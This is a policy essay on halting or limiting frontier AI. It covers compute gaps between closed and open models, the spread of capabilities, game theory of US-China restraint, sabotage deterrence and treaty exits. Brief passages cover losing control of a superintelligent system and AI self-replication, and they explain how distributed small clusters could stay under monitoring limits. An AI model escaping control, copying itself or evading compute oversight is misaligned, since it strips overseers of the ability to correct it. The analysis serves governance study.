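Chinese developers have nearly matched leading American models with much less computation. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on the general index and took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, though Epoch calls that training figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about one-eleventh as much. A chip shortage seems to limit a developer's ability to lead more than its ability to follow, which weakens the case for Amodei's hope that chip controls could give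 the United States a lead of a year or two. Some of Moonshot's efficiency may have come from studying the leaders' published work and their models' answers, so the comparison does not show that its own methods were eleven times better.

### Models the public cannot see

All these comparisons use released models, and closed developers have stronger ones in-house. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch infers that the published frontier is therefore behind the real one. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, was available only to selected partners in April. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, according to the summary by jc-aiwiki (2026).

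The true gap between closed and open models is probably larger than the published one, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. If a company uses a model privately for two months before release and an open developer matches it four months after release, the full gap is six months. Open developers also have unreleased models, which offsets part of the added time. They sometimes announce a model before publishing its weights, and @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that this delay has been growing. The period of private use helps society prepare only if the company tells defenders what it has found.

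Most people cannot run the largest open models on their own hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up for running it uses at least 64 specialised processors. Tom's Hardware notes that the best open model that fits on one processor scores 23 points below the leader on a general index. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) infer that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Some of the contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes such models. The inference also does not account for how cheap it is to rent access. AISI, which paid other companies to run the open models, estimates that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. People can also run smaller models on their own hardware. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer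 graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### The routes by which capabilities spread

An ability can reach new users through cheaper training, cheaper hardware, distillation, theft, published research or the open release of weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route a yearly rate and adds the rates together. For example, if cheaper training alone would bring an ability to some group in two years on average, distillation in three and theft in ten, the yearly rates are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.1. They add up to 0.93, so the group would wait about 13 months on average. Preventing all theft would add only about a month and a half. Stopping distillation as well would extend the average wait to two years.

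GLM-5.3 is a recent example of Kaplan's point that developers can improve a model without more pretraining. Z.ai said it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later stages of training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

The cost of using a given capability also falls. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model comparable to GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Better chips, more efficient models and price competition all contributed. Prices can also rise, as when DeepSeek raised some of its own in August.

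Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for K3's weak results on attacks. A student model would learn most from the kinds of answers its makers collected, which might include few expert attacks. This explanation is plausible but unproven.

Theft could end a developer's lead overnight, while published research narrows it more gradually. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a capable open one four months later. Even publications meant to protect people can help attackers. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Open release spreads capabilities in several of these ways at once, since recipients get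 the finished model and can study or improve it.

### What algorithmic progress does to a compute limit

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed limit on training computation stops being useful. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If an ability now needs *R* times the permitted computation and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the ability comes within the limit after log *R* / log *g* years.

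| Computation needed now | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 10 times a year | Falling 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 times the limit | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

The middle row applies to the MIRI treaty, which sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that governments treated as the frontier in 2024. The treaty's commentary assumes progress of about threefold a year, the slowest of these rates. A ceiling ten times stricter would gain 2.1 years at that rate but only about seven months at the fastest.

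Governments could keep lowering the ceiling on training compute. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, governments would have to cut the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within two years. The draft treaty requires no monitoring below 10²² FLOP, so inspectors would then have to watch far more people, including many doing harmless work. The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress, which is why the treaty restricts research. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year instead, a hundredfold margin would last about 11 years.

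Past rates may not continue under a halt. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, which should slow them down, but existing models could do more of the research. Because the estimates vary so widely, a government could not tell in advance whether its limit would last one year or four.

### Distributed training

A developer could also stay below a limit on cluster size by joining many small clusters over the internet. Slow links make this inefficient, but researchers are developing methods that need less communication between sites.

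The draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips without monitoring. At half capacity, such a cluster performs about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Completing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a year would therefore take 200 clusters, even if slow connections between them caused no delay. At about $500,000 each, the clusters would cost $100 million, which is too much for most criminals but not for a government or a large company. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, after two years the same job could be done with two clusters for $1 million.

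Barnett suggests several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and having internet providers help spot suspicious traffic, though a capable adversary might disguise it. Governments could also permit only smaller clusters. A limit of four chips per cluster would raise the number of clusters needed from 200 to 800, but it would subject many more owners to inspection. Distributed training is a modest threat unless training methods improve quickly, which would make it a serious one.

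### Whom a delay holds back

Keeping a model private delays attackers, but also defenders without access. Commey models the two delays separately. A developer with a dangerous model can control access, give selected defenders an early copy, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions. Anyone denied access looks for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a rival's model.

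In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*), so after one year 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders have one. Publishing the model immediately would have given it to everyone, adding 39 percentage points to the attackers' access and 50 to the defenders'. Amateur attackers, who have little chance of finding a substitute, would gain nearly 100 points.

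Defenders gain more access than sophisticated attackers do, but that does not settle whether to publish. Suppose full access for defenders prevents 10 units of harm, while full access for attackers causes 8 units through sophisticated attackers and 1 through amateurs. Suppose also that the risk of a release nobody can undo counts as another 0.5 units. Publication then prevents about 5.0 units of harm and adds about 4.6, including the 0.5 for irreversibility, so it is slightly better than withholding the model. If amateurs would do 2 units of harm, the added harm rises to 5.6 and the developer should withhold the model.

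Early access for defenders helps only if they finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before general release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate *m* and attackers find substitutes at a rate *s*, the chance of success in a window of *t* years is:

*m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

In the baseline, defenders need about five months on average, so *m* is 2.5. A four-month window then succeeds about 50% of the time and a one-year window about 70%. If defenders need two years on average, as they might for a biological defence, the four-month window succeeds 13% of the time.

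Commey also compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publication with few restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases when Commey narrowed the range and in 32% when he widened it. The results are therefore poor evidence for any one policy, but the model shows what a developer would need to measure before choosing.

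The baseline's weakest assumption is that each group finds a substitute independently. Once a rival publishes a comparable model, attackers, defenders and amateurs all get it on the same day. The measured lags suggest that a rival often publishes one within four to eight months, so withholding a model may achieve less than the baseline implies. But the delay would disappear if every developer published its model because it expected someone else to do so soon anyway.

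### If the frontier stopped moving

If a halt stopped frontier development but left existing models in use, open developers might catch up within a year, unless the halt covered them too. After that, no new dangerous abilities would appear at the frontier and spread.

A halt on training would not freeze abilities completely, because existing models would still become cheaper to run. If running costs kept falling threefold a year, the simulated attack that costs $46 with GLM-5.2 would cost about $1.70 after three years. Lower costs can make up for unreliability by allowing more attempts. Kimi K3 completed that simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and at that rate ten more independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. The chance would be lower on a real network, where defenders would notice some of the failures. Barnett adds that some models become more capable when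 they run for longer, which cheaper computation would make affordable.

Even so, halting the frontier would make defenders' task much easier. A three-year vaccine programme could finish before another threat appeared, and hospitals could work through a list of weaknesses that was growing more slowly. Toner's worst case, in which several new threats arrive within a few years, would become much less likely. But defenders would also get no better models for finding software flaws or designing treatments.

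## Whether rival states would keep to a limit

A halt would give defenders that extra time only as long as every state able to break it kept to it. The United States and China matter most today. Some analysts think the reward for breaking a halt would be too great for either to resist. Others think both would rather stop, and would race only for fear that the other was racing. Inspections would help more in the second case, because they can reassure each country that the other has stopped more easily than they can reduce the reward for breaking the halt.

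### The breakout argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case against relying on a treaty in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a passage quoted in a 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he reasoned that any government alarmed enough to negotiate about advanced AI would also understand its military and economic value, and would know that a country a few months behind might never catch up. He thought breakout, in which a country suddenly exceeds the agreed limit, would be too easy because AI that speeds up its own development could give that country a decisive lead. He expected any arms-control balance to be extremely unstable if the race was close. He added that governments had made poor progress on climate treaties, which he considered a much easier problem.

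Hunter Ash, who has little sympathy for AI safety advocates, argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to whether rival states would keep to a limit on AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the victim of a first strike can still retaliate. Building superintelligence may amount to using it, and a country that had kept to the limit would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks deterrence would work only if leaders put the chance of disaster well above 50%.

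On this view the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. A treaty could then fail even if both governments wanted it to succeed.

### Why the problem may be one of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the usual assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence and conclude that states should not race. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a military advantage large enough to defeat another country's nuclear deterrent, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI abilities improved very quickly, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. But such rapid improvement would also leave the least time to work out how to control the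 system, and a system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it.

A government that expected a rival's superintelligence project to undermine its nuclear deterrent could attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. It might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would not be racing to build it either. Hiding a project of that scale from it would be very hard. It might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Espionage makes things worse, because a government that can steal the research keeps up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

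Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, also known in game theory as a stag hunt. Each state likes mutual restraint best, even better than racing alone, and races only if it expects the other to race. Brodie had raised the same worry about a ban on atomic bombs.

Their argument does not require governments to put humanity ahead of the nation. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it decides to build. To reverse that decision, an agreement would have to convince Washington that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%.

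### A worked example

Two states each choose whether to restrain or race. The table gives the choosing state's scores, which are invented for illustration.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability this state assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If both states expect restraint, or both expect a race, neither gains by doing otherwise. Either situation can persist, so the outcome depends heavily on what each state expects.

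How sure a state must be that its rival will comply depends on the scores given to each outcome. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint scores 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0, so restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will comply is above one in nine. They infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But if restraining alone scored −10 in the table above, because the loser would be at the winner's mercy, a state would need to be 92% sure of its rival. The threshold is low only if states fear a race nearly as much as losing one. Katzke and Futerman think a race is that dangerous, but many politicians do not.

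If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the score for restraining alone returns to 0, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every possible value of *p*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would comply.

Inspections can still make the agreement hold. Suppose the rival detects cheating with probability *q* and responds by racing too, so that both states score 2. Cheating on a compliant rival then has an expected score of 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*, which is less than the 4 points for compliance when *q* is greater than one-third.

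Detection also helps the honest state, because if it catches its rival cheating in time, it can join the race and score 2 instead of 0. With both effects included, a state should keep to the limit if *p* is above 2(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

| Chance of detecting a cheat | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| One-third or less | No confidence is enough |
| 40% | 86% |
| 50% | 67% |
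| 80% | 22% |

Better inspections that raise the detection rate from 40% to 80% might therefore allow suspicious rivals to keep an agreement that only close allies could keep at the lower rate.

The calculation's weak point is timing, because it assumes that a state caught cheating loses its whole head start. If the state kept part of its lead and scored 3, the detection rate would have to exceed one-half to deter it. If it kept enough to score 4, even certain detection would not deter it. The most convincing form of the breakout argument is that the faster AI can improve itself, the less it helps to catch a cheat. A ceiling far below the dangerous level, like the one in the MIRI treaty, gives some protection because a cheat would have further to go, but a ceiling just below that level would give very little.

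### How large the risk of disaster must be

A state that races alone scores 3 or 5, depending largely on how likely it is to lose control of its own system. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* addresses this with two nuclear games. In the first, a bomb costs 1 to build and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed rival. If only one state builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Each state therefore does better by building, whatever the other does. In the second game, both states already have bombs and can retaliate. A state that attacks alone loses 2, and neither state loses anything if both refrain, so each refrains if it trusts the other to. The essay argues that the AI race can resemble the second game.

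In its model, winning the race is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, and a disaster is worth −*D*. The winner loses control with probability *r*. A state that races against a restrained rival has an expected payoff of (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD*, compared with zero if nobody builds. Racing alone is therefore worse than mutual restraint when *r* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. Ash's figure of 50% is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

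The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their estimates an agreement with China is possible, at least in theory. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the 10% figure, because a state that races alone has no rival to lose to.

Even past that point, a state needs some trust in its rival before it restrains itself. In the model, with the same ninefold ratio, it should do so only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also show restraint is at least (1 − *r*)/9*r*. At a risk of 11% it would need to be 90% sure, and at 20% it would need to be 44% sure. If losing the race were as bad as disaster, the second figure would rise to 80%. Aschenbrenner's worry about falling behind therefore still largely applies, because it makes trust harder to establish, even though it gives a state no reason to cheat on a rival it already trusts.

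A leading state may not want an agreement at all. Suppose it expects to win 70% of the time, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Risk of losing control | What the leading state wants |
|---|---|
| Below about 4% | A race, even if the rival would agree to stop |
| About 4% to 10% | Mutual restraint, but it would cheat on a compliant rival |
| Above 10% | Mutual restraint, which it would honour if it trusted the rival |

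Inspections can solve the problem in the middle row because they make cheating risky. They do not help in the first row, where the punishment for cheating is the race the state already wanted. Presidents' and party leaders' estimates of the risk also matter, and these may differ greatly from those of the executives whose views the essay cites.

### What inspections would give away

To explain why arms control is rare even when it would save everyone money, Katzke and Futerman also draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that this is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy.

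Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general fails both tests, but they think a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need unusually large data centres and no country's economy would yet depend on it. A government could protect its secrets by keeping those data centres separate from the computers that run its military AI.

The idea that inspectors could find a separate superintelligence project was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. The companies closest to superintelligence are training commercial products and using them to do their own research, so there may be no such project. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computation. Their case for limiting frontier training is still stronger than any case for controlling AI as a whole, but the line between the two is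 less clear than they suggest.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain one another without a signed agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project. They might start by secretly sabotaging training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. According to the paper, no state would try because each would expect this response. In the worked example, the threat lowers the score for racing alone, much as detection does. The paper proposes combining MAIM with efforts to stop advanced chips from spreading and to remain competitive in AI.

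The threat of attack works only if each government knows roughly how far its rivals have got, and all of them have a similar idea of what would provoke an attack. Each government must also be able to do enough damage to deter its rivals, and they must believe it would risk war.

Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that these conditions hold. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. A state might also reach superintelligence before it was attacked and use it to prevent the attack. Each government would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could cause the war the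 policy was supposed to prevent.

He adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM would depend on states being ready to strike first.

The objection about hundreds of targets is less decisive than it looks, because an attacker that wanted only to delay one training run might need to reach just one site, possibly by hacking. But it would have to keep attacking, and each attack would teach the victim to disperse and protect its computers. The missing threshold is a more serious problem, and a treaty could help with it. The MIRI draft also permits sabotage and air strikes as a last resort, but ties them to a written limit, so a government would at least know what it must not do. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of such a conflict might be enough to enforce a limit once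 leaders understood the danger.

Mazarr would replace MAIM with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and reassure each other by using new abilities with restraint. They would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI progress abroad and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Above all, it would build resilience by protecting data centres and preparing the rest of society for AI-driven attacks and accidents.

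This plan limits attacks on AI projects but lets AI development continue, so it is closer to adaptation than to a halt. It depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one side could dominate. He expects a series of separate incidents instead, and the Hugging Face intrusion was one of that kind. If he is right, the plan is safer than MAIM and much easier to begin. The plan offers little protection against a sudden lead if AI research speeds itself up sharply. His advice to hide and disperse AI infrastructure would also make it harder for inspectors to verify a halt if governments later decided they needed one.

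### How Washington and Beijing responded

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, which prompted both governments to state their positions. Trump replied the next day, during a visit to Ireland. He complained that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He went on to call the warnings a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He summed up the stakes as "Whoever wins AI, wins."

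These remarks imply a belief that the risk is very low and winning is very valuable, and confidence that the United States is ahead. A government with those beliefs belongs in the first row of the table for a leading state, where better inspections would not help. Its leaders would have to change their minds about the danger before an agreement was possible.

Other American politicians were less dismissive. Vice President JD Vance said Americans should not fear AI but acknowledged its risks, as NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation could give China an advantage, but wanted to agree on safeguards with industry leaders. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries demanded immediate action, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and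 competitive hurdles*.

Beijing objected mainly to the chip controls in Amodei's plan, which would also restrict China's access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry warned that fearmongering and confrontation could disrupt efforts to govern AI. It wants the United Nations to have a central role in those efforts, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These statements do not show whether China would accept a limit that bound it and the United States equally. A government that is behind in AI has some reason to welcome such a limit, but less reason if chip controls would keep it behind while the limit lasted.

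US and Chinese trade negotiators held a first session on AI during meetings between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Later that week, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold another session by the end of November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

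US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The governments left this out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military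 Action, Bessent Says* reported. It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue took place in November.

None of this limits how capable AI systems may become. The military understanding prohibits little that either government would otherwise want to do, and neither has described a way to verify compliance. The incident channel could be more valuable, because a government whose AI agents accidentally attacked foreign computers could use it to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. That would reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding, but it would not show whether either country was secretly training a more powerful model.

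The dispute over chips continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not change the competition for supremacy.

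In principle, Washington could offer to relax these controls if China accepted a verified limit, but the offer may lose value over time. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the chips they were allowed to buy because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

### More than two capable states

Katzke and Futerman expect that only rich states with AI companies, large data centres and chip factories could attempt superintelligence. As training becomes cheaper, more countries may join them, and trust between two governments would then no longer be enough to keep a limit in place.

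In the first example, a state restrains if it is at least two-thirds sure that nobody else will race. If it thinks each rival has a 90% chance of restraining, and that the rivals decide independently, the chance that all of them restrain is 73% with three rivals, 66% with four, and 35% with ten. Since 66% is just below the threshold, a state with four rivals would race even though it thinks each of them is very likely to restrain, and its rivals could make the same calculation about it.

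Real governments would respond to one another's decisions, which could help an agreement hold. If the United States and China agreed, they could withhold chips from a country that refused to join, as the MIRI treaty proposes. With more members, more intelligence services would be looking for cheats. A crowded race is also less attractive to enter, because each entrant is less likely to win. Two dominant states that trusted each other could probably hold a larger group together for a while, but their control would weaken as other countries learned to make chips or to train powerful models with fewer of them.

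Deterrence by sabotage works less well among many states than between two. Among five states, each government has to judge the progress of four rivals, which makes 20 assessments in all, compared with two when there are only two states. A government whose training run failed might not know which rival had sabotaged it, or whether any had, and could retaliate against the wrong country.

A larger group is also more likely to include a government that sees little danger in superintelligence. If four states put the risk of losing control at 20% and a fifth put it at 2%, the fifth might race even if it was certain the others would comply. The terms of a limit would have to satisfy the capable government least afraid of losing control, or the others would have to be able to stop that government from racing.

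## How a period of restraint could end

Suppose the governments able to build superintelligence agreed on a limit and kept to it for several years. They might then lift it as planned because the danger had passed, or abandon it while the danger remained. They might also want to keep it but be unable to, because chips, methods or models had spread too far.

### Lifting the limits as planned

Proposals for restraint usually describe how to impose limits in far more detail than how to remove them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews older treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover countries that want to leave early.

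Finke considers a cap on training computation that China and the members of NATO would accept and later raise in steps. He calls a requirement for raising it a relaxation condition. His cap does not include the MIRI treaty's limits on research, so models trained under it would keep improving even before anyone voted to raise it. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, then after five years a developer could train a model within the cap that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start.

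Finke ranks four criteria for judging the conditions for relaxing restraint. The first is accuracy, or how well a condition tracks whether the danger has really passed, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it on paper. The second is preservation of sovereignty, or how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind and leave the agreement. The third is verifiability, or whether the parties can agree that someone has met the condition. The fourth is precedent, or whether similar conditions have worked before. This ranking assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

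| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limits are permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one state leave | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
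| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of these grades are debatable. An absence of incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, but Finke himself points out that a good record under the limits is weak evidence about systems the limits forbid. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose. A global project would remove competitive pressure, but its managers would still have to decide when it was safe to go ahead. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

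Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's resilience, earns a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to measure. The parties could appoint a council of experts, but a government might disagree with the council about how to weigh mass unemployment against a small chance of extinction. The parties could instead set a practical test, but a model might pass it and still be unsafe. In one trial that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had relaxed its limits after the first trial would have done so too soon.

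Finke therefore recommends that the parties impose the limits first and write the conditions for relaxing them later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke adapts this two-step approach from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. He reverses the order because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

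The plan realistically accounts for how little anyone knows today, but its limits end by default. A government that wanted to resume development would only have to reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. Finke leaves open what would happen if the parties still disagreed after seven years.

By contrast, the MIRI treaty has no end date, so its limits stay in place by default. Only the Executive Council can amend it, and only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block their removal. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits after alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored global project. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment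 or the concentration of power. A conference would review the agreement every three years.

These conditions are more demanding than a fixed end date, and it is uncertain whether anyone could meet them under a halt. Researchers would build their record on systems no more capable than the treaty allowed, but the experts would have to judge whether the same methods would control far more capable ones. In 2023, Amodei objected to a pause on the grounds that models were too simple to teach researchers much. His objection would apply to some extent to any fixed ceiling, though it has less force now that models are more capable.

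Finke reports that the physicist Anthony Aguirre believes there are levels of AI ability that nobody should ever develop, so an agreement to forbid them would need no condition for relaxing it. International law still provides ways out of even a permanent treaty. All the parties can agree to end it, or one party can leave if an unforeseen change has removed an essential basis for its consent and radically altered its obligations. Finke thinks the second might apply if a country outside the agreement came close to having more advanced AI than the signatories had.

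A permanent ban makes more sense for a specific ability, such as an AI system copying itself without human help, than for an amount of computation. A computation cap blocks harmless systems as well as dangerous ones, and regulators have to adjust it as methods improve. But nobody has yet defined the dangerous abilities precisely enough to stop a determined developer from evading the definition. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

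### Abandoning the limits

Governments have often left or broken arms agreements, though some agreements have lasted for decades.

| Treaty | How long it has held | Who left or cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 13 years, to the end of 1936 | Several parties broke or evaded it, and Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 30 years | The United States left in 2002 |
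| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | In force since 1970 | North Korea left in 2003 |
| START I (1991) and New START (2010) | 15 years each, the second to February 2026 | Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | In force since 1975 | Nobody has left, but Russia has admitted a violation |

Like a cap on computation, the Washington Naval Treaty restricted measurable inputs, in this case the size and guns of warships. Governments responded by spending on whatever the limits didn't cover. During the 1930s Japan built up to its allowance and expanded its naval air force, much as developers under a computation cap would turn to better training methods. According to *International Conference on Naval Limitation Begins*, from the reference publisher EBSCO, Japan formally renounced the treaty on 29 December 1934, which started a two-year notice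 period. The other parties protested but took no effective measures to punish Japan, the same article reports.

American and British leaders were not very alarmed, because they expected to win any race that followed. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute quotes the Los Angeles Times of the day as saying, "So now for a naval race!" The race led to war in the Pacific. The case supports the worry that a state confident of winning will do little to save an agreement. But it is a poor guide to how quickly an AI agreement could collapse. A battleship took years to build, which gave rivals time to respond, while a large training run takes weeks or months.

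The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer parallel in one respect, since it restricted a technology that did not yet work well. President George W. Bush gave two reasons for leaving it, neither of which was Russian cheating. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and the treaty kept the United States from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. An AI agreement between the United States and China could likewise fail even if both complied, because a country outside it began to catch up. But leaving the treaty did not give the United States a defence that could stop a full Russian attack. A country that left an AI halt might gain a much larger advantage, so others would have more reason to respond at once.

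The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the most encouraging record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that almost every country without nuclear weapons in 1968 joined and stayed without them. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and all three are believed to have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it before it took effect, and left in 2003. The treaty survived, and many members still refuse to recognise the withdrawal.

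The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is now under strain. In May 2026 its review conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row, which the conference president called disastrous, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In October Iran's parliament put withdrawal on its agenda. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* notes that members can leave on three months' notice and that Iran has enriched uranium to 60%, well above the level civilian reactors normally need. On 23 November Iran's foreign ministry said the country was still a party and was meeting its obligations, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*.

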